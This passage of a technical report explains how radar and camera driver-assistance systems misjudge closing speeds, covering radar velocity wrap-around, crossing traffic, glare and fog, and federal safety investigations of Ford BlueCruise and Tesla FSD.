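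Ford has told regulators that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse, according to Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. The evidence from the two fatal crashes largely supports both statements, but the design was part of the problem because it relied on drivers to cover a gap that many of them did not know about. Ford had some warning of this. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company research from 2018 and 2019 in which some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings. Ford says it improved the displays and alerts before the launch and has found no sign of confusion since. After the NTSB's findings, Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations,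 CBT News reported.

As of early December 2026 EA25001 appeared to be still open, and no recall had followed from it.

### The new emergency-braking standard

When Ford built the two cars, no US rule required automatic emergency braking or set a minimum performance for it. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires it on new light vehicles. As the NTSB summarises the standard, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stopped one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the brakes must come on, but the standard does not specify how much they must reduce the impact speed. The requirements also apply in the dark with low-beam headlights.

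To stop from 62 mph, a car must start braking at least 146 feet (about 45 m) before the stopped car, even at 1 g. The Philadelphia Mach-E registered the Elantra at 15 m. Carmakers' systems will therefore have to recognise stopped cars at about three times that distance, at night, without frequent phantom braking.

Both fatal crashes happened above 62 mph. To estimate the standard's possible effect in San Antonio, the NTSB calculated that if the brakes had come on at the same 146 feet, the Ford would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. Citing a study of US crash data, it put the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76 percent at the higher speed and under 1 percent at the lower one. But the standard does not require braking to begin at 146 feet when the car is going faster than 62 mph, and the NTSB calls the benefit speculative. A system that began braking half a second before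 impact would still meet the requirement as the NTSB describes it, and would hit the stopped car at about 65 mph.

The standard also does not cover cruise control, so a car could comply and still not respond to stopped vehicles until emergency braking activated. In November 2024 NHTSA rejected a petition to reconsider the rule and made only minor changes. As of the NTSB's March 2026 report, most vehicles had to comply by 1 September 2029.

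## Radar speed readings for fast, crossing and newly seen traffic

In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's software classified the stopped Elantra correctly, but far too late. A working radar can also detect a vehicle in good time but give it the wrong speed. Research groups documented several such errors in 2026, involving fast oncoming cars, cars crossing at junctions and vehicles the radar had only just detected.

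### Speeds that wrap around

A radar's speed reading wraps around to a false value beyond λ/4T in either direction. At 77 GHz the wavelength λ is 3.9 mm, and if the time T between chirps is 50 microseconds,

limit = 0.0039 / (4 × 0.00005) = 19.5 m/s

A car closing at 30 m/s comes 1.5 mm nearer between two chirps, which shortens the signal's round trip by 3 mm, or 0.77 of a wavelength. A phase shift of 0.77 of a turn forward looks the same as 0.23 of a turn back, and the processor selects the smaller change. The radar's readings repeat every 39 m/s, twice the highest speed it can measure unambiguously, so it reports 30 − 39 = −9 m/s, a car receding at 9 m/s. The distance is still correct, but a planner that uses this speed has no reason to brake.

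Fang and colleagues recorded this error on the road with RaMOD, their system for finding moving objects with a small single-chip radar. The radar could measure radial speeds up to 23.2 m/s, and the test car was travelling at about 14 m/s. An oncoming car closed at 25.8 m/s in one frame and 24.4 m/s in the next, but the radar measured it as receding at 20.6 and then 22.0 m/s. As the car drew nearer, it moved further to the side, so its radial velocity fell to 21.0 and then 19.3 m/s, and the radar measured both correctly. Between the second and third frames, a tenth of a second apart, the reading jumped by 43 m/s while the true radial velocity changed by 3.4 m/s.

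A designer can raise the limit by sending chirps closer together, but finer angle measurement pushes the other way. Radars often gain angular detail by using several transmit antennas that take turns, and each extra antenna lengthens the wait between two chirps from the same one. Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RadarOSV*, put two radars with opposite strengths on one car:

| | Imaging radar | Single-chip radar |
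|---|---|---|
| Transmit antennas | 12 | 2 |
| Smallest sideways angle it can separate | about 1.3° | about 14° |
| Speed limit | 3.4 m/s | 23.2 m/s |
| Reading for a car closing at 18.6 m/s | receding at 1.7 m/s | closing at 18.6 m/s |

The oncoming car's speed wrapped around the imaging radar's unambiguous speed range three times. This is a drawback because telling a stopped car from an overpass on a motorway requires the finer angular resolution that imaging radar provides.

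Speed readings from stationary objects wrap too. When the RaMOD test car drove at 28 m/s, the signs and barriers straight ahead appeared to recede at 18 m/s. Software can allow for this by using the car's own speed to calculate what reading stationary objects will give. But a moving vehicle gives the same reading as a signpost beside it if its speed over the ground, measured along the line of sight, is a multiple of the repeat interval. For the radar with chirps 50 microseconds apart, the lowest such speed is 39 m/s, or 140 km/h. For the imaging radar, these speeds include 24, 49 and 73 km/h. A filter that discards stationary echoes by speed would discard these vehicles as well.

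### Undoing the wrap

The true speed is always the reading plus some whole number of repeat intervals, so the software only has to find the number. Malvezzi and colleagues do this for a race car that reaches 70 m/s with radars that measure up to 26.5 m/s. They predict what the radar ought to measure and choose the whole number n that brings the reading closest to the prediction:

n = (expected speed − reading) / (2 × limit), rounded to the nearest whole number

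The method works as long as the prediction is wrong by less than the limit. Malvezzi and colleagues use it to estimate their own car's speed, which onboard motion sensors also follow continuously, so the prediction is rarely far off. They can also discard any echo that disagrees strongly with the prediction, as a likely ghost or a moving object. A planner needs the speeds of those moving objects, and the predictions for them have to come from the track.

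In the earlier example of a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped car 120 m ahead, the 50-microsecond radar would give a reading of −9 m/s. If the track started with the correct closing speed of 30 m/s, the formula gives (30 + 9) / 39 = 1, and the software restores 30 m/s. If the designer chose to start new tracks at the speed of surrounding traffic, say 20 m/s, the expected closing speed is 10 m/s and the formula gives 19 / 39 = 0.49, which rounds to 0. The software then keeps the reading and treats the stopped car as pulling away at 9 m/s, whereas using the expected closing speed of 10 m/s, though also wrong, would have produced light braking.

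Distance measurements can reveal the error. Over a tenth of a second the gap shrinks by 3 m, whereas a car receding at 9 m/s would have widened it by 0.9 m. The 3.9 m difference is several times the distance that a typical radar can resolve, so two scans are enough. But the software must attach both echoes to the same track, and it may reject the second because it is so far from the position predicted using the wrong speed.

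Newer systems use a neural network to decide whether a speed reading has wrapped. RaMOD outputs two speeds for each object, one uncorrected and one unwrapped, along with the probability that the reading has wrapped. Fang and colleagues report that it chose correctly 99.87 percent of the time. That is a strong result, but each remaining error is about 46 m/s. At a rate of 0.13 percent, these errors would add only 0.06 m/s to the average speed error, which was 1.1 m/s, so the average is almost no help in judging how often a system reports a closing car as receding. Readings from traffic going the same way seldom wrap, so including them probably makes the overall percentage higher than it would be for fast oncoming cars alone.

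RadarOSV combines the two approaches. One network uses both radars and several frames to make a rough estimate of the radial velocity that cannot wrap. The system then takes the four strongest Doppler peaks at the object's position and adds copies of each, shifted up and down by one repeat interval. A second network chooses among these 12 candidates and the rough estimate. On about 13,300 moving objects, the average error in radial velocity was 0.51 m/s, compared with 0.82 m/s for the rough estimate alone and 0.55 m/s without the shifted copies.

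Whether speed readings wrap depends partly on how the manufacturer designs the radar. A Continental production radar used in a later experiment has a speed range of ±300 km/h (83 m/s). At 77 GHz, this range requires chirps about 12 microseconds apart, unless the unit unwraps its readings internally. Fang and colleagues also suggest that a single 12-antenna radar could alternate between an imaging mode and a mode in which one antenna transmits. In the second mode, the radar could measure speeds up to about 41 m/s without wrapping, a twelvefold increase. The two modes together would take 43 ms, and the team is still studying the idea.

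### Crossing traffic

Unwrapping recovers only the radial velocity, the part along the line of sight. Fang and colleagues show a RadarOSV failure in which a car crossed from the left at 5.9 m/s, with a radial velocity of only 1.5 m/s. The system estimated the car's speed at 1.2 m/s, missing almost all of the 5.7 m/s across the line of sight.

RadarOSV estimates crossing velocity from how an object's position changes over three frames spanning 0.2 s, during which an object crossing at 2 m/s moves 0.4 m. At a distance of 30 m, the imaging radar's angular resolution of 1.3 degrees corresponds to 0.7 m, so the movement is too small to resolve. That does not fully explain the failure, since at 5.7 m/s the car would have moved 1.1 m. The training data probably contributed. Fang and colleagues note that most objects in it travel along the road rather than across it, and that the system often underestimates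 crossing speed at roundabouts and junctions. For two slower cars in the same scene, the system estimated radial velocity roughly correctly but got the direction wrong by more than 45 degrees.

One suggested remedy is to use a longer series of frames. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes half a second to cross 0.7 m, and a car at 14 m/s travels 7 m in that time while the radar collects the frames.

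The usual shortcut assumes that vehicles travel parallel to the road. RaMOD does this, dividing the radial velocity over the ground by the cosine of the object's angle. The assumption works on a motorway but fails at a junction. For example, a car might be 30 m away, 30 degrees to the left, and driving straight across at 10 m/s towards the vehicle's lane. Its radial velocity is 10 × sin 30° = 5 m/s towards the radar. The shortcut turns this into an oncoming car at 5 / cos 30° = 5.8 m/s, staying 15 m to the left. The planner would predict no conflict, although the car would reach the lane in 1.5 s. The division also magnifies small errors as the angle grows. At 80 degrees, an error of 0.5 m/s in the radial velocity becomes 2.9 m/s.

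### Neighbouring and slow vehicles

Even a purely radial speed can be assigned to the wrong vehicle. At each distance and angle, the Doppler spectrum has a peak for every speed present. If two vehicles are at the same distance and too close in angle for the radar to separate, their peaks appear in the same spectrum, and the software has to work out which peak belongs to which vehicle. The single-chip radar's angular resolution of 14 degrees corresponds to about 7 m at a distance of 30 m, or two traffic lanes.

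In one of the RadarOSV failures, an oncoming car was moving at 14.0 m/s beside a car moving at 5.5 m/s, and the system estimated the oncoming car's speed at 5.3 m/s. If a vehicle approached it at 10 m/s, the true closing speed would be 24 m/s and the estimated one about 15 m/s. Over a gap of 50 m, the estimated time to collision would be 3.3 s instead of 2.1 s, which could make a left turn across the oncoming lane look safe. In another scene, the estimated speeds of a truck and the car beside it were both wrong by 3 to 4 m/s. The imaging radar could separate such pairs by position, but RadarOSV takes its Doppler readings from the coarser radar.

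When Fang and colleagues replaced their selection network with a rule that picks the strongest peak, the average error rose from 0.51 to 1.30 m/s, the highest of all the variants they tested. The strongest echo at a given position often comes from a wall, a parked car or a larger object nearby.

Slow traffic is similarly hard to distinguish from the background. RadarOSV tends to label pedestrians and queuing cars as stationary when they move at less than 2 m/s, especially when the vehicle carrying the radar is moving, and then sets their speed to zero. It recognised 91.3 percent of 13,306 moving objects as moving.

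RaMOD has a more worrying gap, because it can delete the slower vehicles ahead that a following car most needs to brake for. To remove the background, it deletes every echo with a speed that a stationary object anywhere in its view could produce. It ignores angle because the small antenna smears strong echoes sideways. If the car carrying the radar is travelling at 30 m/s, it closes at 20 m/s on both a guardrail post 48 degrees to the side and a car straight ahead travelling the same way at 10 m/s, so RaMOD deletes both. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removes a small share of moving road users, mainly much slower ones ahead and travelling the same way.

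### The first speed of a new track

A track also needs a starting speed. In *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026), Xie, Lisus and Barfoot at the University of Toronto tested how much the choice of starting speed matters, using a roof-mounted radar that turns through a full circle four times a second. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s moves 5 m between scans.

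The researchers used seven test sequences from Boreas-RT, a collection of drives recorded with both lidar and radar. Software had already located the vehicles in the lidar data, smoothed their paths and produced a box for each vehicle in each radar scan, for a total of 852,000 boxes. The researchers fed these boxes directly to a standard tracker based on a Kalman filter and varied only the starting speed of each new track, which was zero, the vehicle's true speed, or an estimate from the Doppler shift.

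In the fastest traffic, where vehicles averaged at least 25 m/s, the average speed error was 25.96 m/s when tracks started at zero speed and 1.51 m/s when they started from the Doppler reading. An error of about 26 m/s at that speed means the tracker was treating moving cars as stationary. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a wrong starting speed faded within about a second because each new distance reading brought it closer to the true speed. Here the tracker predicted that a car would still be where it was last detected, so it did not match the car to the next box, which was more than 6 m away. It started a new track at zero speed instead, and the same thing happened at the next scan, so the error was never corrected.

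A tracker that mistakes a moving car for a stationary one can overestimate or underestimate the closing speed. If a vehicle is following another at a steady 30 m/s, the tracker reports a closing speed of 30 m/s instead of zero, which can cause phantom braking. If the other car is oncoming at 30 m/s, the tracker reports a closing speed of 30 m/s instead of 60 m/s.

The errors began at about 10 m/s, when a vehicle moves 2.5 m between scans and its successive boxes barely overlap. By the same reasoning, a sensor with ten scans a second would reach that point at 25 m/s, and one with 20 scans a second at 50 m/s. Most forward-facing car radars scan faster than the spinning radar, so they should not be expected to make the same 26 m/s error. A lidar with ten scans a second is more at risk, and an ordinary pulsed lidar has no Doppler reading to provide an initial speed estimate.

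The spinning radar alternates between chirps that rise in frequency and chirps that fall so that it can measure speed in a single turn. Motion makes a vehicle appear slightly too near in one and slightly too far in the other, and the difference gives its radial velocity. The software then assumes that the vehicle is moving in the direction its box points, and calculates the full speed from the angle between that direction and the radar's line of sight. This fails when the vehicle is almost exactly side-on, so the software gives no estimate within 15 degrees of that position, and the track's speed starts at zero. The method therefore helps least with crossing cars. In a separate check on 243,999 vehicle observations, the software produced an estimate for 82 percent, and 82 percent of those estimates were within 2 m/s of the true speed, or about two thirds of all observations.

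Tests with perfect boxes leave out the errors a real detector makes. It misses some vehicles, reports some that aren't there, and puts boxes slightly out of place or at the wrong angle. An error in the angle matters because the speed is calculated from it. If a vehicle points 60 degrees away from the line of sight and has a radial velocity of 10 m/s, its speed is 10 / cos 60° = 20 m/s. If the detector draws the box at 70 degrees, the calculated speed is 29 m/s.

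Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the test with boxes from two radar detectors, RaFD and SIRA. The table covers all traffic, most of it slow or parked. The tracking score starts at 100 and falls each time the tracker misses a vehicle, reports one that isn't there, or confuses one vehicle with another.

| Boxes | Starting speed | Average speed error | Boxes missed, of 852,000 | Tracking score |
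|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Zero | 1.31 m/s | 54,440 | 76.9 |
| True | Doppler | 0.25 m/s | 39,384 | 90.5 |
| RaFD | Zero | 1.64 m/s | 253,293 | 32.2 |
| RaFD | Doppler | 0.50 m/s | 252,524 | 42.6 |
| SIRA | Zero | 1.07 m/s | 357,849 | 37.6 |
| SIRA | Doppler | 0.44 m/s | 357,258 | 41.9 |

With both detectors, Doppler still cut the speed error in the fastest traffic from about 27 m/s to under 1.5 m/s. But this error counts only vehicles that the tracker found, and with real detectors the tracker missed 30 to 42 percent of the boxes, regardless of the tracks' starting speed. In the fastest group, the tracking score stayed slightly below zero even with Doppler, which means that errors outnumbered real boxes. The lidar-based labels are also imperfect because they omit vehicles that the lidar could not detect, so a radar that finds one of them loses points.

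### Wheels

Radar can read a range of speeds from a rolling wheel. The point touching the road is momentarily still and the top moves at twice the car's speed, so a car at 20 km/h can return echoes from 0 to 40 km/h. Engineers call this spread micro-Doppler. Zaumseil, Engert and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures*, drove a car past a stationary research radar at 20 km/h and found that the wheels produced 67 percent of the detections. Software that mistook a wheel echo for an echo from the car's body could badly misjudge the car's speed.

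Their neural network estimated speed well, with an average error of 1.4 km/h. When they replaced the wheel speeds with the speed of the body, the error rose to 2.6 km/h and missed detections rose from 34 to 50. They conclude that the wheel echoes help, but the evidence is weakened because they trained the network on the original data and tested it on altered data, which can hurt performance by itself. The wheels were also recognisable only up to 14 m away, a range that is useful for firing an airbag early but too short for braking from motorway speed.

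### Ghosts

A radar echo can also bounce off another object on its way back and create a ghost, a detection where there is no object. Suppose a car is 50 m ahead and a steel barrier runs along the road 5 m to the side. Part of the car's echo reaches the radar by way of the barrier, arriving from 11 degrees to the side after a path about 1 m longer. The radar then reports a second car half a metre farther away and beyond the barrier, with almost the same closing speed as the real one. In this case the ghost's position shows that it is false, but its speed alone does not, so a tracker that attached the ghost to another vehicle's track would give that vehicle a plausible but wrong speed.

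In the wheel experiment, 29 of the 34 missed detections happened within 5 m of the radar. Zaumseil and colleagues attribute these misses to ghosts, hidden wheels and fewer echoes from the car, so the share caused by ghosts is unclear.

### Interference between radars

Another car's radar can drown out an echo because its signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of distance, while an echo weakens with the fourth power. If the target is a typical car and both it and the car with the other radar are 100 m away, the other radar's signal is about 12,600 times stronger than the echo, calculated with the formulas in Aydogdu, Keskin and colleagues (2020), *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving*.

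The effect of interference between two radars depends on how similar their chirps are. If the chirps match, the processor treats the foreign signal as an echo and reports a strong ghost target at a distance set by the signal's timing. An attacker can do this on purpose, which is called spoofing. If the chirps differ, the interference spreads out as noise and hides weak echoes. In a simulated six-lane highway, a radar could still detect a car 150 m away, but pedestrians more than 50 m away became hard to detect. These results come from calculation, and in 2020 Aydogdu and colleagues thought drivers were unlikely to notice any problem yet. They expected interference to get worse as cars carried more radars.

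Radars can delete chirps that interference has spoiled, or vary the pauses between chirps so that they are less likely to line up with another radar's. Longer chirps also help, because the share of samples that interference hits is inversely proportional to chirp length, but they lower the maximum speed the radar can measure. Halving the chirp length to measure faster traffic doubles the share of samples hit.

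### Misalignment

A knock to the bumper can turn a radar slightly, which affects its position readings much more than its speed readings. If the radar is 1 degree out, it places a car 120 m ahead 2.1 m to one side, more than half a lane. A car stopped in the lane can then appear to be on the hard shoulder, or a parked car can appear to be in the vehicle's path. The error in closing speed straight ahead is less than 0.01 m/s at 30 m/s, because the cosine of a small angle is almost 1.

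An error in the radar's angle measurement affects speed more for objects to the side than for those straight ahead. When the car is travelling at 30 m/s, a stationary object 45 degrees to the side closes at 21.2 m/s, and one at 46 degrees closes at 20.8 m/s. If the measured angle is off by 1 degree, the software subtracts the wrong amount for the car's own motion and gives the stationary object a speed of 0.4 m/s. An error of 3 degrees would produce 1.1 m/s, about the pace of a slow pedestrian.

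The software can use the same geometry to check the radar's alignment. When the vehicle drives straight, the stationary objects that close fastest are directly ahead. If they consistently appear 1 degree to the left, the radar has turned, and the software can correct for it or report a fault.

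## Tesla's camera-only driving in glare, fog and dust

Radar struggles with angles and wrapped speeds, but fog, dust and low sun barely affect it. Cameras measure angles well but work poorly in those conditions, and Tesla relies on them alone. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

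Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether that software works. The investigation is formally about the warning, but in several of the crashes it is based on, the car had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

### The crash near Rimrock

On 28 November 2023 a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed Johna Story, 71, on an Arizona highway. CBS News identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the place as Rimrock. Story had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had already crashed in blinding sun, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. The sun was setting, and drivers heading west could hardly see, CleanTechnica (2025) reports in a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Carscoops reports that the Tesla's video shows a road obscured by direct sunlight.

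The published accounts do not give the distance or closing speed that the software assigned to Story, or whether it detected her at all. The earlier crashes show that human drivers could not cope with the glare either, and the Tesla's driver, who was supposed to catch the system's mistakes, was looking into the same sun as the cameras.

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the car's data will not become public through a trial.

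### Four crashes, then nine

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Carmakers must report certain driver-assistance crashes to the agency, and four of Tesla's reports described crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists the Rimrock death and one other crash with an injury. The other three crashes all involved Model 3s and happened between March and May 2024, according to Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes*.

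On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the case included nine crashes, two of which NHTSA had learned of from Tesla during the investigation, and the agency was reviewing six more. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, with a late warning or none. In each of these, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

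Losing track of a vehicle can cause a different error from never detecting it. Suppose a Tesla is following 40 m behind a car, both at 25 m/s, when glare hides the car and it starts braking at 4 m/s². If the tracker assumes the hidden car is still moving at its last known speed, then two seconds later the planner still uses a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of zero. The real gap is 32 m and the real closing speed is 8 m/s, which leaves 4 s to a collision at that speed. If the tracker deletes the car's track instead, the planner treats the lane as empty and may speed up, as the Tesla in Culver City did when its lead vehicle moved aside. The planner also treats the lane as empty if the software never detected the car. NHTSA has not published which of these failures occurred in each crash.

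Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the degradation detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. By Tesla's estimate, the update would have made no difference to the other six, and it might not have prevented the three. NHTSA did not know when Tesla released the update or which cars had received it.

The count of nine crashes is also probably too low. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all crashes with FSD engaged in a uniform way. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that opened the engineering analysis, this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. The count also can't be turned into a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD covers in fog or glare.

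### How a one-pixel error becomes a wrong speed

Anything that blurs or hides an object's outline changes the distance that a camera infers. Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 1.5 m high at 100 m:

h = fH / Z = 1,000 × 1.5 / 100 = 15 pixels

If a car 100 m ahead appears 15 pixels tall, a one-pixel error shifts its estimated distance by 6 to 7 m. The software places the car at 107 m if it measures 14 pixels and at 94 m if it measures 16. This error hardly changes how soon the vehicle should brake, but it has a much larger effect on the estimated closing speed. When the gap shrinks at 30 m/s, the car is 97 m away a tenth of a second later, and its image has grown by only 0.46 pixels, less than half the one-pixel error.

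The table shows what the software would calculate if it measured the first image perfectly and the last image half a pixel too short. The true closing speed is 30 m/s throughout.

| Time between images | True growth of the image | Calculated closing speed | Distance the vehicle travels meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.46 pixels | −2.4 m/s (pulling away) | 3 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.6 pixels | 25.0 m/s | 15 m |
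| 1.0 s | 6.4 pixels | 28.3 m/s | 30 m |

In clear weather, tracking a car for half a second or more makes up for how little its image grows from one frame to the next, and software can do better still by combining many images. Random errors largely cancel out when images are combined. Glare and fog also cause errors in the same direction in image after image, and these do not cancel out.

A distance error does little harm if it is a constant proportion of the true distance. If haze hides the lowest tenth of the car ahead in every image, the software places that car 11 percent too far away but also overestimates the closing speed by 11 percent, so its estimate of 3.3 s to collision is still correct. It calculates the required braking as 5.0 m/s² instead of 4.5, which errs on the safe side.

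The error is dangerous when the software detects a smaller share of the car ahead as the vehicle approaches it. Suppose the software first measures the car's full height of 15 pixels, then half a second later stronger glare hides a tenth of that height. The image should now be 17.6 pixels tall, but the software measures 15.9 and places the car at 94 m instead of 85 m. It calculates a closing speed of 11 m/s, a time to collision of 8.5 s and a necessary deceleration of 0.65 m/s². The true figures are 30 m/s, 2.8 s and 5.3 m/s², so an error of less than two pixels makes the software calculate that almost no braking is needed when the vehicle should be braking firmly.

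The reverse happens when a vehicle emerges from fog and more of the car ahead becomes visible with every image. The car's outline grows faster than it would from the approach alone, so the software overestimates the closing speed, which can cause phantom braking.

Software can estimate a car's distance without assuming its height by using the point where the tyres meet the road. With a camera 1.4 m above a flat road, that point lies 14 pixels below the horizon for a car 100 m away. If haze or dark shadow hides the tyres and the software uses the bottom of the bumper, 0.3 m above the road, as the contact point, it measures 11 pixels and places the car at 127 m. FSD's neural networks do not apply these formulas one by one, but they work from the same pixels and cannot recover an edge that is missing from the image.

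### What glare, fog, dirt and darkness do to an image

The precision with which software can locate an edge depends on contrast, the difference in brightness across the edge. Roughly,

error in pixels = noise × width of the edge / contrast

Suppose a car's dark outline differs from the road by 60 brightness levels, the edge is spread over 2 pixels and the noise is 3 levels. The error in the edge's position at any one point is then 0.1 pixels.

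Fog scatters away light from the car ahead and adds a grey glow, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. Visibility is conventionally defined as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. In fog with a visibility of 200 m, about 22 percent remains at 100 m, so the 60 levels of contrast drop to 13 and the error rises to 0.45 pixels, as much as the car's image grows in a tenth of a second. Averaging along the width of the car, about 18 pixels, would cut the random part of the error to roughly a quarter. At 50 m, 47 percent of the contrast remains, so the measurement improves quickly as the gap closes, but a car braking at 7 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 64 m to stop. Distant objects normally look paler, so a network trained mostly on clear images may also judge a pale car in fog to be farther away than it is.

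Glare adds stray light to the image, scattered inside the lens and by dust on the windscreen. When the sun is ahead, the backs of the cars in front, which matter most, are also in shadow. Suppose that in one exposure a pixel receives 10,000 photons from the road and its neighbour receives 5,000 from the back of a car. Photons arrive at random, so a count of 10,000 varies by about 100, and the difference of 5,000 is easy to detect. If glare adds 100,000 photons to both, the counts are 110,000 and 105,000, with a variation of about 330. The difference is still 15 times the variation. But if each pixel can record only 50,000 photons, both reach that limit and the camera can't distinguish the car from the road.

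Cutting the exposure to a third brings both pixels back into range. The difference between them is then about 1,700 photons, roughly nine times the variation of 190. An ordinary processed image has 256 brightness levels and compresses the brightest of them, so the same difference may shrink to four or five levels.

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the networks take the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed image. That would help by preserving faint differences in bright regions, but it could not restore a pixel that was already full or remove the extra noise from stray light. "Eliminates" is therefore too strong unless Tesla has also changed the optics or the sensor. In April 2026, Tesla executives said the company had changed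 cameras on older vehicles to address the problem, Transport Topics reports.

Airborne dust acts like fog but can have a sharp edge, so visibility may fall from kilometres to a few metres within a second or two of driving. Dirt or a water drop on the lens blurs or covers one patch of the image. If it spreads an edge over 6 pixels instead of 2, the measurement error triples. In the dark, less light reaches the camera from the car ahead, so the camera has to lengthen its exposure, which adds blur whenever its own vehicle pitches or shakes. An unlit car may be invisible to the camera. The camera may see only the two tail lamps of a lit car, perhaps 1.4 m apart and so 14 pixels apart at 100 m, and the glow around each lamp makes the spacing harder to measure.

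### Detecting that the cameras cannot see

In fog, an empty road and a road with a hidden car can produce the same camera image. The planner can therefore rely on a report of no vehicle ahead only within the cameras' visible range, so it needs an estimate of that range.

Dirt is easy to detect because it stays in the same pixels while the scene moves past, and strong glare is easy to detect because it saturates pixels, which software can count. InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'* describes Tesla owners who got a message to check a camera in direct sun although the lens was clean, which suggests that the software detects some glare. Thin fog and dust are harder to detect because they lower contrast gradually and leave no sharp boundary. The software could compare the farthest lane marking it detects with the farthest that should be visible on that road, but a worn marking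 or the crest of a hill gives the same result as fog.

Tesla appears to use trained classifiers to detect when its cameras can't see well. NHTSA asked the company how many images of fog, glare and dust it had used to train its "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and its "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and where it had set the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. If the cameras lose sight of the road on 1 drive in 1,000, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those cases but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other drives, it gives about 11 false alerts for each correct one. Drivers would soon stop taking the alerts seriously, and a company would be tempted to raise the threshold or soften the alert.

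In 2024 Tesla softened its "FSD Degraded" alert by changing the colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Its reasons are not public. Drivers watching the road can easily miss a silent yellow message, and distracted drivers are even more likely to miss it.

An alert also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. If a driver needs 2 s to take over and then brakes at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 m before braking starts and 64 m while braking. The total is 124 m, or a little over 4 s of driving at the original speed. The system has to warn the driver when its range of vision drops below about 124 m, well before the cameras are blind.

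Slowing down would help more than an alert alone. If the cameras can see 60 m, a car with the same reaction time and braking could stop within that distance from up to 18 m/s (41 mph). The vehicle could slow to that speed by itself, which would protect the driver even in glare that blinds both the cameras and the driver. NHTSA has asked whether FSD slows down in poor visibility, and by how much.

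### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August. Request 8 in the agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) deals most directly with closing speed. In it, NHTSA asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies an object, and the accuracy of its relative-velocity measurement, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where Tesla has no such figures, it must provide comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ.

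Those numbers would answer much of what the calculations above can only illustrate. If FSD detects a car in fog at 100 m but gets its closing speed wrong by 20 m/s, a better warning about poor visibility would not fix the underlying error. If the speed is accurate whenever FSD detects a car, the problem is that its detection range is too short.

In Request 7, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise a fog bank or dust cloud after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. Request 16 covers changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and false braking in poor visibility, including any trade-offs against missed detections, such as the one Ford accepted with its speed rule. NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout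 conditions", and asked whether each was accurate.

In Request 4, NHTSA asks Tesla for all communications, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier, and for an explanation of how the document relates to changes in the design. The agency describes it as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar catches things that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title. NHTSA's description is better evidence because the agency has read the document, but it does not include the document's findings.

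On 5 August, Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to answer its requests. The agency moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the requests for "Radar Saves Us", the photon-counting material, the data on individual crashes and the list of design changes. The deadline for the request on velocity accuracy stayed in August.

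As of early December 2026, no public version of Tesla's answers appeared to be available, and there may never be one. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier reply. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 crash reports, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight. The investigation still appeared to be open, with no recall.

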